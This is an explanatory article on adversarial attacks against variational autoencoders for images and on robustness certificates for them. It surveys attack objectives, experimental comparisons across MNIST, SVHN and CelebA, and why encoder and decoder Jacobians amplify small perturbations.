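# Adversarial attacks on variational autoencoders and certificates of their robustness

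## What is a variational autoencoder, and what would it mean to attack or certify one?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a machine-learning model that compresses an input, such as an image, into a short vector of numbers and rebuilds the input from that vector. It consists of two neural networks, which are functions with many parameters that are adjusted during training. The encoder maps the input to a probability distribution over short vectors. The model draws one vector at random from that distribution, and the decoder maps it to a reconstruction of the input. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the model as a way to learn how data arise from hidden causes. VAEs have since been used to generate images and text and to estimate the state of wireless channels, and they often serve as a first stage that condenses raw input for another system.

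VAEs, like image classifiers, are vulnerable to small changes in their input. Someone who knows the model can change a picture in a way that a person might ignore but that makes the VAE reconstruct something else. Researchers have worked on finding such changes and on proving, for a given model, that no change below a stated size can do much harm.

### From an image to a code and back

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the model receives 784 brightness values, running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Take a handwritten 4, and a VAE whose codes have 50 coordinates, the size that Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, chose for this dataset. The encoder turns the 784 values into two vectors of 50 numbers each, the encoder mean μ(x) and the encoder standard deviation σ(x). Together they fix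 a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in each of the 50 coordinates. The model then draws a noise vector η, whose entries come independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and forms the latent code

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · η

with the multiplication done coordinate by coordinate. Where the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation 0.1, a noise value of 0.5 gives 1.25, and a noise value of −1 gives 1.1. The decoder g has no randomness of its own under the usual convention. It takes the 50 numbers in z and returns 784 brightness values, the reconstruction g(z), which should look like the original 4. A second run on the same image draws new noise and produces a slightly different 4.

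Keeping the noise in a separate variable, η, makes the code a smooth function of the encoder's outputs for any fixed η. Gradients can therefore flow from the reconstruction back through the decoder and the encoder, so training can adjust both networks at once. An attacker can extend the same gradient computation to the input pixels.

An ordinary autoencoder assigns each input a single code and adds no noise. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), its codes can therefore collapse into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and a point from an empty region decodes to something meaningless. The noise in a VAE discourages this because the decoder must learn to reconstruct each input from a whole neighbourhood of codes around its mean. A term in the training objective also helps by pulling all the distributions towards a common centre. *Advances in Variational Inference*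 (2017) points out that removing this term and setting the noise to zero turns the VAE back into an ordinary autoencoder.

### What training rewards

For each training input x, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's Gaussian for x, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution over codes. The prior is usually the Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. E is the average over draws of z from q(z|x).

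The expected log-likelihood, E[log p(x|z)], measures how probable the original image is under the decoder's output. A white pixel contributes ln 0.9, or −0.11, if the decoder gives white a probability of 0.9, but −2.30 if that probability is only 0.1. These contributions are summed over 784 pixels, so the term is higher when the reconstruction is more faithful.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In words, it is the extra surprise, on average, for somebody who expects outcomes to follow one distribution when they really follow the other. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. For the Gaussians in a VAE, Kingma and Welling derive a simple formula, in which each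 coordinate of the code adds

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The KL penalty is 0 for a coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ½ (4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.8, for one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1.

The whole objective is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to x. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the difference is a KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the distribution over codes that the decoder and the prior jointly imply for x. Raising the bound therefore improves both the model of the data and the encoder.

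The reconstruction and KL terms conflict. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each coordinate of the code as a noisy channel. The channel transmits nothing if its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 for every input. It can carry more only if the means for different inputs move apart or the noise shrinks, and the KL term penalizes both. A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a factor β, which is usually above 1; setting β = 1 gives the plain VAE. A higher β makes the distributions for different inputs broader and more overlapping, so less information passes through the code and reconstructions usually get worse.

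In exchange for the lost detail, a β-VAE has a more orderly latent space. Burgess and colleagues trained a plain VAE and a β-VAE on pictures of a single blob at varying positions. The plain VAE spread the two coordinates of position over four latent dimensions, and in some places a small step in the code made the reconstructed blob jump. With β = 150, the model used two dimensions, and small steps moved the blob only slightly. The remaining dimensions of a β-VAE may go unused. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found that some dimensions had a KL divergence near zero, and so gave the decoder almost no information about the input, while others kept high values.

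### A sender, a receiver and a picture of a kitten

A wrong reconstruction does harm only if somebody relies on it. Kos and colleagues describe such a case. Two people want to exchange images over a network, and to save bandwidth they share a VAE and send only latent codes. For MNIST, this would mean sending 50 numbers instead of 784. The attacker has a copy of the VAE and can't control the data that pass between them, but can put a picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the picture, which looks like a kitten even on close inspection, so they encode it and send the code. The receiver decodes it and sees, for example, a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

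The same kind of attack can work when a VAE compresses data for storage instead of for sending over a network. If a surveillance system compressed its video with a VAE before analysing it, a successful attack would make the system analyse scenes chosen by the attacker.

The kitten is an illustration; the experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers and celebrity faces. On MNIST, Kos and colleagues altered digits other than 0 so that the model would reconstruct them as 0. When they aimed the alteration at the latent code, it worked on almost every digit. Random noise of the same size did not significantly change the reconstructions, so the model generally tolerates disturbance but fails in particular directions, which an attacker finds by optimization. The digit results come from a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with an additional network that judges how realistic the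 outputs look, and from decoding the encoder's mean directly, without sampling noise. When Kos and colleagues restored the sampling, it made little visible difference on most examples, and the attack generally still worked.

### How large a change, and how fast it grows

A perturbation is the change δ that the attacker adds to an input x, so that the encoder receives x + δ. Without a limit on δ, the problem is trivial because the attacker could replace one image with another. Researchers set the limit with a norm, a measure of the size of a vector. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The L-infinity norm is the largest change at any one pixel. Changing four pixels by 0.5 each gives an L2 norm of 1 and an L-infinity norm of 0.5. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 each gives a larger L2 norm, 2.8, but a smaller L-infinity norm, 0.1.

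The successful alterations of digits had an average L2 norm of 2.96, or a typical change of about 0.105 per pixel. Such changes may be visible, but the scenario requires only that a person still recognise the original digit. For comparison, work on classifiers of small colour photographs has often used an L-infinity limit of 0.031, or 8 steps on a scale of 256.

How much a perturbation moves the code depends on the slopes of the encoder. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) uses the Jacobian of the encoder mean, a table of these slopes whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of μ(x) changes as pixel j changes. For the MNIST model, the table has 50 rows and 784 columns. An entry of 3 means that raising pixel j by 0.01 moves coordinate i by about 0.03. Each input has its own Jacobian.

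The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call it the worst-case gain. Unlike the Jacobian, which can vary with the input, it is a single number for the whole function. For example, suppose the encoder mean is 3x² for a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1. The slope, 6x, is 0.6 at x = 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 6 at x = 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 6. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A layer that doubles one coordinate and multiplies another by 5 has a Lipschitz constant of 5.

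The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their individual constants. If the encoder mean has Lipschitz constant 5 and the decoder 4, then a perturbation of L2 norm 0.1 moves the mean code by at most 0.5, and the image decoded from that mean by at most 2. The true movement may be far smaller, because the direction the encoder stretches most need not be the one the decoder stretches most. Multiplying the constants of all the layers takes little compute, but Brau and colleagues note that the result is typically much too pessimistic for a network trained without regard to its Lipschitz constant.

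### Surviving attacks and proving that none exist

The obvious way to test a model's robustness is to attack it. A model that withstands every known attack has what researchers call empirical robustness, which lasts until somebody finds a better attack. In a standard cautionary example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them seemed strong because their gradients were missing or misleading, which made common attacks fail. With attacks designed to get around this problem, they defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. They observe that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022)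 see no reason to expect VAE defences that have only passed tests to hold up any better.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of harm, so it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. For classifiers the idea is simple, and one way to certify them uses the Lipschitz constant. A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. Suppose the best label scores 3, the runner-up scores 1, and the scores as a whole have Lipschitz constant 1. Then no perturbation of L2 norm up to 2/√2, about 1.41, can change the label, by a theorem that Brau and colleagues state.

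A classifier may be very hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it, and one that is easy to certify may have a certified radius too small to be useful. Most methods prove less robustness than the model has, so the absence of a certificate does not mean that an attack exists. A certificate also covers only perturbations within its stated limit. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a guarantee in terms of a norm is unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the image. Stability does not imply correctness either, and they give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which can be certified everywhere but is useless. Similarly, if a VAE's decoder ignored the code and always returned the same grey square, no perturbation could change the reconstruction. A certificate for a VAE therefore means little without a measure of how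 well the model reconstructs ordinary inputs.

The classifier's certificate does not carry over to VAEs because it relies on a label that stays exactly the same until the input crosses a boundary. A reconstruction is a set of continuous values with no such boundary. Camuto and colleagues point out that any perturbation will change it, if only slightly. Practically every VAE, including very good ones, would therefore fail a test that required its output to stay constant.

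Randomness adds a further difficulty, since the reconstruction varies even when δ is zero. In a coordinate with standard deviation 0.1, two codes for the same untouched image typically differ by about 0.14. Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* that the usual certification methods assume a network that returns one output for each input. A VAE returns a distribution of outputs for each input, and the attacker can choose among infinitely many inputs, so the proof has to hold for the worst of those distributions. Even then, the proof cannot rule out every unlucky draw, because a Gaussian gives some probability to codes arbitrarily far from its mean. A useful certificate for a VAE therefore has to specify how far the reconstruction may move before the movement counts as harm, and how often it may exceed that limit.

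## How do attackers find small input changes that alter the reconstruction?

An attacker solves an optimization problem much like training, but keeps the weights of the encoder and decoder fixed and adjusts the pixels of a single image. The attacker needs a copy of the model to compute the gradients.

Nearly all published attacks fit one of two forms, which Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, write down in general terms. Let f be the part of the model that the attacker works on, such as the encoder, and let Δ measure the difference between two of its outputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a second image x_t, the target, and solves

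minimize Δ[ f(x + δ), f(x_t) ] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ c.

In an untargeted attack there is no second image, and the attacker only wants the output to end up far from where it started:

maximize Δ[ f(x + δ), f(x) ] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ c.

The early attacks used a penalty instead of the hard limit c. The attacker minimizes Δ + C‖δ‖, where a larger C keeps the perturbation smaller. The attacker doesn't know the perturbation's size until the optimization finishes, so two models attacked with the same C may receive perturbations of different sizes. Barrett and colleagues switched to a hard limit to make comparisons between models more consistent. With either method, the attacker usually also keeps every pixel of x + δ within its valid range.

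### Matching the code of a target image

Suppose the original is a handwritten 4 and the target is a 0. In a latent attack, the attacker encodes the 0 once and stores its encoder mean and standard deviation. They add a small random δ to the 4, encode the result, and measure the difference between its latent distribution and that of the 0. The gradient of this difference shows whether brightening or darkening each of the 784 pixels would bring the two distributions closer. The attacker adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, then repeats the process. The search does not require the decoder, because the decoder's only input is the latent code. If the altered 4 and the 0 have the same latent distribution, they also have the same distribution of reconstructions.

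When δ has a hard size limit, the attacker shrinks it after any step that takes it over the limit. If the L2 limit is 3 and δ has norm 4, they multiply every entry by ¾. If the L-infinity limit is 0.1, they clip every entry to between −0.1 and 0.1. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. Kuzina and colleagues ran it for 50 steps from 10 random starting points per image, because a single run can get stuck at a poor solution. They allowed L-infinity changes of up to 0.2 on digits but only 0.1 on celebrity faces, where noise becomes obvious sooner.

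The measure of difference, Δ, was at first a matter of trial. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, were among the first to attack autoencoders of any kind. For ordinary autoencoders, the L2 distance between two codes was good enough. For VAEs, the KL divergence between the two latent distributions worked better, and it also makes more sense for an encoder that returns a distribution. For two Gaussians, each coordinate adds

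ln(σ_t / σ_a) + (σ_a² + (μ_a − μ_t)²) / (2σ_t²) − ½

where a marks the altered image and t the target. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the coordinate adds 50. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the same gap adds only 2. The KL divergence thus puts most of the pressure on coordinates that the encoder fixes precisely, whereas the L2 distance treats the two gaps alike.

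The KL divergence is not symmetric, so the attacker can compute it with the altered image's distribution first, with the target's first, or average the two results. In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues compared these options with the distance between encoder means on handwritten digits and Fashion MNIST (clothing images). None was consistently the strongest. Kos and colleagues had earlier used the L2 distance between codes, and in one version they aimed at the average code of all images of the digit zero instead of the code of a single zero.

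### Going through the decoder or a classifier

The more obvious plan is to optimize the reconstruction itself. In an output attack, the attacker draws a code z for the altered image, decodes it and compares the result with the target. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, use the objective

minimize ‖g(z) − x_t‖₂ + C‖δ‖.

Kos and colleagues built their output attack from the VAE's own training loss. They changed the reconstruction term to compare the altered image's reconstruction with the target's reconstruction instead of the target itself, so that the attack doesn't require details the decoder cannot produce. With either comparison, every step has to run forward and backward through the decoder, which makes output attacks slow.

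Their third attack trains a small classifier to predict a label from the latent code, leaving the VAE unchanged, and then uses any of the many established attacks on classifiers to find a perturbation that makes it predict the target label. This can fail because the classifier may mislabel the altered image's latent code. On MNIST, the classifier was 98.05% accurate on ordinary images, and the attack made it predict the target label every time, but many of the altered images did not decode to the target digit. When the target was a 4, most reconstructions looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues suggest that the classifier sometimes confidently labels latent codes unlike any in the training data, which the decoder cannot turn into plausible images.

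### Attacks without a target

A saboteur may not care what the reconstruction shows as long as it is wrong. For this case Camuto and colleagues introduced the maximum damage attack, which solves

maximize ‖ g( μ(x + δ) + η · σ(x + δ) ) − g( μ(x) ) ‖₂

with a cap on the size of δ. The first term is a random reconstruction of the altered image, and the second is the reconstruction of the original with the noise switched off. Barrett and colleagues sample a code for the original as well, so that both sides contain noise. Of all the objectives, this is the closest to the quantity that a certificate has to bound.

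Camuto and colleagues also found that most of the attack's damage came through the encoder's mean output rather than its standard deviation output. They tested this by feeding the altered image to the mean alone, to the standard deviation alone, or to both, for 25 images per VAE on three datasets.

An attacker can also ignore the decoder and simply push the code as far as possible. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, reduce this to a problem in linear algebra. For a small perturbation, the encoder mean is close to a linear function:

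μ(x + δ) ≈ μ(x) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian of the encoder mean at x. The squared distance that the mean moves is then about ‖Jδ‖², and the attacker maximizes this over all δ of norm at most 1. J does not depend on δ, so the attacker has to compute it only once per image. The best δ points in the direction that J stretches most.

The formula gives δ and −δ the same value, but the encoder is nonlinear and may respond to them differently. Kuzina and colleagues found that different starting points led to different perturbations, so they computed six for each image. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. Their 2022 attack avoids this approximation by maximizing the symmetric KL divergence between the latent distributions of the altered and original images, recomputing the gradient at every step.

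An untargeted attack needs a hard limit on the size of the perturbation. Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted latent attack with a penalty instead, and it usually failed to give a reasonable image. The distance from the original code has no upper bound, so the optimization can keep enlarging the perturbation to move the code further. A targeted attack has a natural end point because the distance to the target cannot fall below zero.

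The untargeted attack still does considerable harm when the size of the input change is limited. Kuzina and colleagues measured this with multi-scale structural similarity, a score that compares the patterns in two images at several levels of detail and equals 1 when they are identical. For a plain VAE on MNIST, the similarity between the reconstructions of the original and altered images was 0.70 when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and 0.36 when the limit was 0.2. They also attacked a simple classifier that took the latent code as its input, choosing input changes to maximize the classifier's error. Changes of up to 0.1 per pixel cut its accuracy on MNIST from 90% to 8%.

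Untargeted attacks on autoencoders still usually search for the perturbation that most changes the code or the output. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) warn that this search often stops at a weak perturbation because the gradients shrink as they pass through the network. A model can therefore look more robust than it is.

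### How much distortion a target costs

Attackers can succeed against image classifiers with changes that nobody would notice. Tabacof and colleagues hoped to find something similar in autoencoders, a point at which a slightly larger perturbation would suddenly flip the reconstruction to the target. They drew 25 random pairs of original and target images and ran the latent attack on each pair with 100 values of the penalty C, from 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) to 2²⁰ (about one million). They did this on MNIST and SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from photographs. The VAEs were small, with 20 latent coordinates for MNIST and 100 for SVHN.

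Each run gives one point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how far the attacker moved the input, and the vertical axis shows how far the reconstruction still is from the target, averaged over 100 random codes. Together, the points for one pair show the full range of trade-offs available to the attacker. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues later named these graphs distortion–distortion plots.

The points fell along a nearly straight line instead of showing the sudden drop, so each gain in closeness to the target required a proportional increase in distortion. The line ended at what Tabacof and colleagues call a hinge, where the altered image's latent distribution essentially matched the target's and further distortion gained nothing. The hinge came well before the perturbation was as large as the difference between the two images, so the attack did more than turn one picture into the other.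 Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged, but by tuning C by hand, the researchers found compromises in which the input still resembled the original and the reconstruction approached the target. SVHN was much easier to attack than MNIST, and VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders.

For comparison, they ran the same procedure on classifiers. The probability of the wrong label did jump suddenly as the distortion grew, but the jump disappeared when they plotted the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead. The logit undoes the classifier's last step, which turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If each unit of distortion raises the wrong label's logit by 2, starting from −4, the logit climbs steadily through −2, 0, 2 and 4, while the probability goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Most of the change in probability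 happens in the two middle steps.

Tabacof and colleagues conclude that an attack's progress toward its target increases steadily with input distortion in both autoencoders and classifiers, and that the final normalization in classifiers hides this relationship and helps the attacker. This linear relationship describes only one attack on small models, and a stronger attack could reach the same target with less distortion.

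### Three attacks on the same model

Kos and colleagues were the first to compare several attacks on the same model. They ran each attack for 1,000 optimization steps on MNIST. The perturbation sizes and running times were as follows.

| Attack | Mean L2 norm, MNIST | Mean L2 norm, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 examples, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 examples, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 | 242 |
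| Output | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 | 895 |
| Classifier-based | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 | 274 |

The output attack took three to four times as long as the latent attack because it uses the decoder. On MNIST, the two attacks were equally successful when aimed at the same image, but the output attack needed larger perturbations. The classifier-based attack was clearly worse than the latent attack on MNIST. On SVHN, Kos and colleagues found no penalty value that made it effective, so the small norm of its perturbations, 1.77, does not show that it was efficient.

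The largest gap appeared between the latent and output attacks on SVHN. With a zero as the target, about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced a convincing zero, compared with about 5 of 100 output attacks. The comparison is not quite fair, because the latent perturbations were about 19% larger on average. Both attacks used the same penalty weight, but each balances perturbation size against a different quantity, so the same weight does not limit both to the same size. A different weight might have narrowed the gap, but the 19% size difference seems unlikely to explain all of it.

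On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Kos and colleagues instead got better results from the output attack, with a mean L2 norm of 8.98 against 9.78 for the latent attack. They judged the faces by eye because faces, unlike digits, do not fall into natural classes. Their overall conclusion that the latent attack consistently gives the best results fits the digits and house numbers better than the faces.

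It is unclear why Kos and colleagues succeeded with output attacks when Tabacof and colleagues, who also tried to minimize the distance between the reconstruction and the target, only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues remark that the failed attack sounds similar to their own, but that the earlier paper does not give its exact settings. The models also differed, since Kos and colleagues got their main results with a VAE-GAN, which reconstructs images more sharply than a plain VAE. The measure of distance may also matter. When an attacker compares images pixel by pixel, a grey mixture of a 4 and a 0 counts as progress towards the 0, and the optimization may stop there.

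### A score for resistance, and a model that seemed immune

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, including two of the three people behind the 2016 experiments, ran a much larger study. They attacked plain VAEs, convolutional VAEs (whose layers scan an image with small filters) and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up its image in steps. DRAW can also use attention, a movable window that restricts each step to part of the image. The researchers varied the dataset, the size of the code, the number of DRAW steps (1 or 16), whether DRAW used attention, and the layer under attack. They tested each of the 72 resulting combinations on 20 pairs of images from its dataset.

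To compare so many cases, they turned each distortion–distortion plot into a number, the area under the curve. For one pair of images, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Run the attack with 51 values of the penalty C, including zero, and average 128 attempts at each value.
2. Plot the distortion of the input against the distance between the reconstruction and the target.
3. Rescale the horizontal axis so that 0 means no distortion and 1 means the full distance between the original and the target.
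4. Rescale the vertical axis so that 1 is the target's distance from the reconstruction of the untouched original, and 0 is its distance from the model's own reconstruction of it, which is the best an attacker can expect.
5. Join the points with straight lines and take the area underneath.

If no perturbation brings the reconstruction any closer to the target, the curve stays at the top and the area is 1. If the curve falls in a straight line and reaches the bottom at a distortion of 0.4, the area is that of a triangle with base 0.4 and height 1, or 0.2. The published scores are multiples of 0.01, so these cases would score 100 and 20, and a higher score means greater resistance. The averages over all three datasets were:

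| Model | Score against latent attacks | Score against output attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

The 16-step DRAW model with attention looks almost immune to latent attacks, but the output attack cut its score to 47. Both scores measure the distance from reconstruction to target at each level of distortion, so harmful perturbations existed that the latent attack had failed to find. A high score against one attack therefore doesn't limit the damage another attack can do. The lower of the two scores is the better estimate of a model's resistance, though it may still be too high.

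Without attention, DRAW scores 75 against latent attacks, three times the plain VAE's score, but 26 against output attacks, about the same as the plain VAE's 27. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the repeated steps and the attention mechanism both add to DRAW's resistance. The results for output attacks support their conclusion about repeated steps only when attention is present. With attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the score from 37 to 47; without it, the score barely changed, from 27 to 26.

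In these results, latent and output attacks were about equally strong on a plain VAE, so output attacks can work, and their failure in 2016 probably came from the set-up. Which attack was stronger again depended on the data. For the plain VAE, the latent attack did better on MNIST (a score of 27 against 35), the two were level on SVHN (19 each), and the output attack did slightly better on CelebA (27 against 31). The CelebA result agrees with that of Kos and colleagues, but their wide gap on SVHN did not recur. The models, optimizers and distance measures all differed, so it is unclear which of them produced that gap.

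Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found SVHN the easiest dataset to attack, as Tabacof and colleagues had. They call CelebA the hardest, but MNIST was harder by their own averages over all attacks and models, at 47 against CelebA's 40. They leave open why some models and datasets are harder to attack than others.

None of their attacks reconstructed the target well without visibly distorting the input. The scores are a rough guide to the size of these distortions. If the curve for a plain VAE fell in a straight line to the bottom, a score of 25 would mean that the attacker had to change the input by half of its L2 distance from the target to get the full effect.

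### When has an attack succeeded?

An attacked reconstruction can partly resemble both the target and the original. Because there is no label change to mark success, as there is with a classifier, researchers have had to decide for themselves how to count such cases.

Kos and colleagues used their latent classifier to measure how often attacks succeeded. They decoded the altered image's code, encoded the reconstruction and classified the new code. This second encoding improved the classifier's accuracy on attacked images by 60% on average. They reported the share of reconstructions that left their original class and the share that landed in the target class. Both rates depended heavily on the digits involved. For example, the classifier-based attack turned a 4 into a 0 much more easily than a 0 into an 8.

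Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues object that this method works only for labeled data and checks the reconstruction's class but not its appearance. If the target is a zero, any reconstruction classified as a zero counts as a success, even if it looks nothing like the target. The original distortion–distortion plots took appearance into account but left the reader to compare curves by eye. The area score needs neither labels nor a threshold, but it relies on L2 distance, which can be large for two pictures that look alike, such as a digit and the same digit shifted by a pixel. It also gives weight to distortions too large for a real attacker to hide. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues preferred it to the alternatives they tried because it agreed best with their impression of how well the models resisted attacks.

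For untargeted attacks, Camuto and colleagues measure how much less probable the original image becomes when the decoder uses the altered image's code. The measurement requires no label or target.

In their 2021 experiments, Kuzina and colleagues used structural similarity to compare both the images and their reconstructions. The altered image should be similar to the original, but its reconstruction should differ from the original's reconstruction. They also measured the attack's effect in the latent space by summing the symmetric KL divergences between the latent distributions of the altered and original images. The two approaches can give conflicting results. On Fashion MNIST, they attacked β-VAEs with 500 targeted perturbations, one for each pairing of 50 originals with 10 targets. As β increased, the attacks moved the latent distributions less, which suggests a more robust encoder, but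 the reconstructions remained closer to the target than to the original.

This is likely because a higher β draws all the latent distributions together. In these models, the average KL divergence from the prior fell from 15.1 at β = 1 to 3.9 at β = 10. When the codes for a shoe and a shirt are closer together, a smaller shift can turn one into the other.

Kuzina and colleagues then attacked NVAE, a much larger model trained on CelebA. NVAE is a hierarchical VAE, so its latent variables form many levels, with the top ones controlling the general layout of the image and the lower ones its details. The attack matched only the top levels of the target's code. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, had used hierarchical VAEs as part of a defence, but with extra penalties during training that NVAE doesn't use.

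When the attack matched only the top two levels, the altered faces had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals. Their reconstructions had a similarity of 0.65 to the target's reconstruction and only 0.25 to the original's, and they took on the target's head position, hairstyle and smile. The study covers only 45 altered images, but its attack comes much closer than those in the 2018 experiments to being both convincing and hard to see. Matching more levels made the attack worse. With eight, the reconstructions were slightly more similar to the original's (0.46) than to the target's (0.42), although the measured shift in latent space nearly tripled, from 281 to 803.

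## Why does a small change in the input become a large one in the output?

A perturbation passes through two networks, and each can enlarge it. The encoder turns a change in the pixels into a shift of the latent code, and the decoder turns that shift into a change in the reconstruction. For a small perturbation δ both steps are close to linear, so the reconstruction changes by about

J_g J_μ δ

where J_μ is the Jacobian of the encoder mean and J_g is the Jacobian of the decoder.

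### A worked example

Suppose a VAE has a two-dimensional code and J_μ has singular values 8 and 0.5 at some image. Singular values are stretch factors, so to a first approximation the mean code moves 8 times as far as the input along one direction in pixel space and half as far along a perpendicular direction. A perturbation of length 0.1 therefore shifts the mean code by 0.8 if it points along the first direction and by 0.05 if it points along the second. If the image has 784 pixels, perturbations along the remaining 782 perpendicular directions do not move the mean code at all, to the same approximation.

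Whether a latent shift of 0.8 is large depends on the encoder's standard deviation. If that is 0.1 in both coordinates, the shift is eight standard deviations. The codes drawn for this image during training almost always fell within three or four standard deviations of the mean, so the decoder learned to reconstruct the image from codes in that range and may produce something quite different from one so far outside it. The smaller shift, 0.05, is half a standard deviation, and codes that far from the mean were common in training. If the decoder stretches both shifts by a factor of 5, the smaller one moves the reconstruction by 0.25 and the larger one moves it by 4, which makes the damaging perturbation forty times larger in the output than it was in the input.

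This also explains why random noise was harmless in the experiments of Kos and colleagues. An attacker puts the whole length of the perturbation into the direction that the encoder stretches by 8. A random perturbation of length 0.1 spreads over all 784 directions, so typically only 0.1/√784, or about 0.0036, of it lies along that direction. The resulting shift is about 0.03, less than a third of a standard deviation.

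Ramanaik and colleagues point out that some unevenness of this kind is unavoidable, because an encoder that maps many pixels to few coordinates must be insensitive to most input directions. Training can add more by making some singular values very large and others nearly zero. The researchers measured the singular values of individual layers and found mild unevenness in a β-VAE and in TC-VAE, a related model that discourages dependence between the coordinates of the code. NVAE had near-zero singular values in many layers. A high ratio of largest to smallest singular value does not by itself mean strong amplification, because the ratio can be high just because the smallest value is close to zero. Near-zero values mainly weaken the gradients that an attacker follows.

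### The direction that does the most damage

Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, describe the encoder's stretching with a pullback metric. A metric is a rule for measuring lengths. The pullback metric measures a small change in the input by how far it moves the code, instead of by how much the pixels change. If the encoder had no noise, the squared movement would be

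‖J_μ δ‖² = δᵀ G δ, with G = J_μᵀ J_μ.

A VAE's code also depends on the noise vector η, through z = μ(x) + σ(x) · η. For a fixed η, the Jacobian of the code is J_μ plus the Jacobian of the standard deviation, J_σ, with each row multiplied by the matching entry of η. Squaring this gives cross terms that contain η once, and these average to zero because η has mean 0. The terms that contain η² average to 1 times the rest, which leaves

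G = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ.

G is a symmetric matrix, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it only stretches, each with an eigenvalue λ. If δ is a sum of these eigenvectors with coefficients c₁, c₂, …, the average squared movement of the code is λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …. The attacker's budget fixes the total c₁² + c₂² + …, so the code moves most when δ lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the worked example, if the standard deviation doesn't vary with the input, the eigenvalues are 64 and 0.25. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the leading eigenvector then gives an average squared movement of 0.64, while one of the same length with equal coefficients gives 0.32.

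Kuzina and colleagues had used the same argument in 2021 with J_μ alone. The extra term may not change the attack much, because Camuto and colleagues traced most of the damage to the encoder mean, even for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 10.

The argument holds only to first order, for perturbations small enough that the Jacobians stay roughly constant. The direction it identifies also moves the code furthest, but may not change the image most. If the decoder stretched the shift of 0.8 by a factor of 5 and the shift of 0.05 by a factor of 100, the output would move by 4 along the encoder's leading direction and by 5 along its weak one. Khan and Storkey account for this in a second version of the metric, which measures the change in the output by placing the decoder's matrix J_gᵀJ_g between the encoder's Jacobians.

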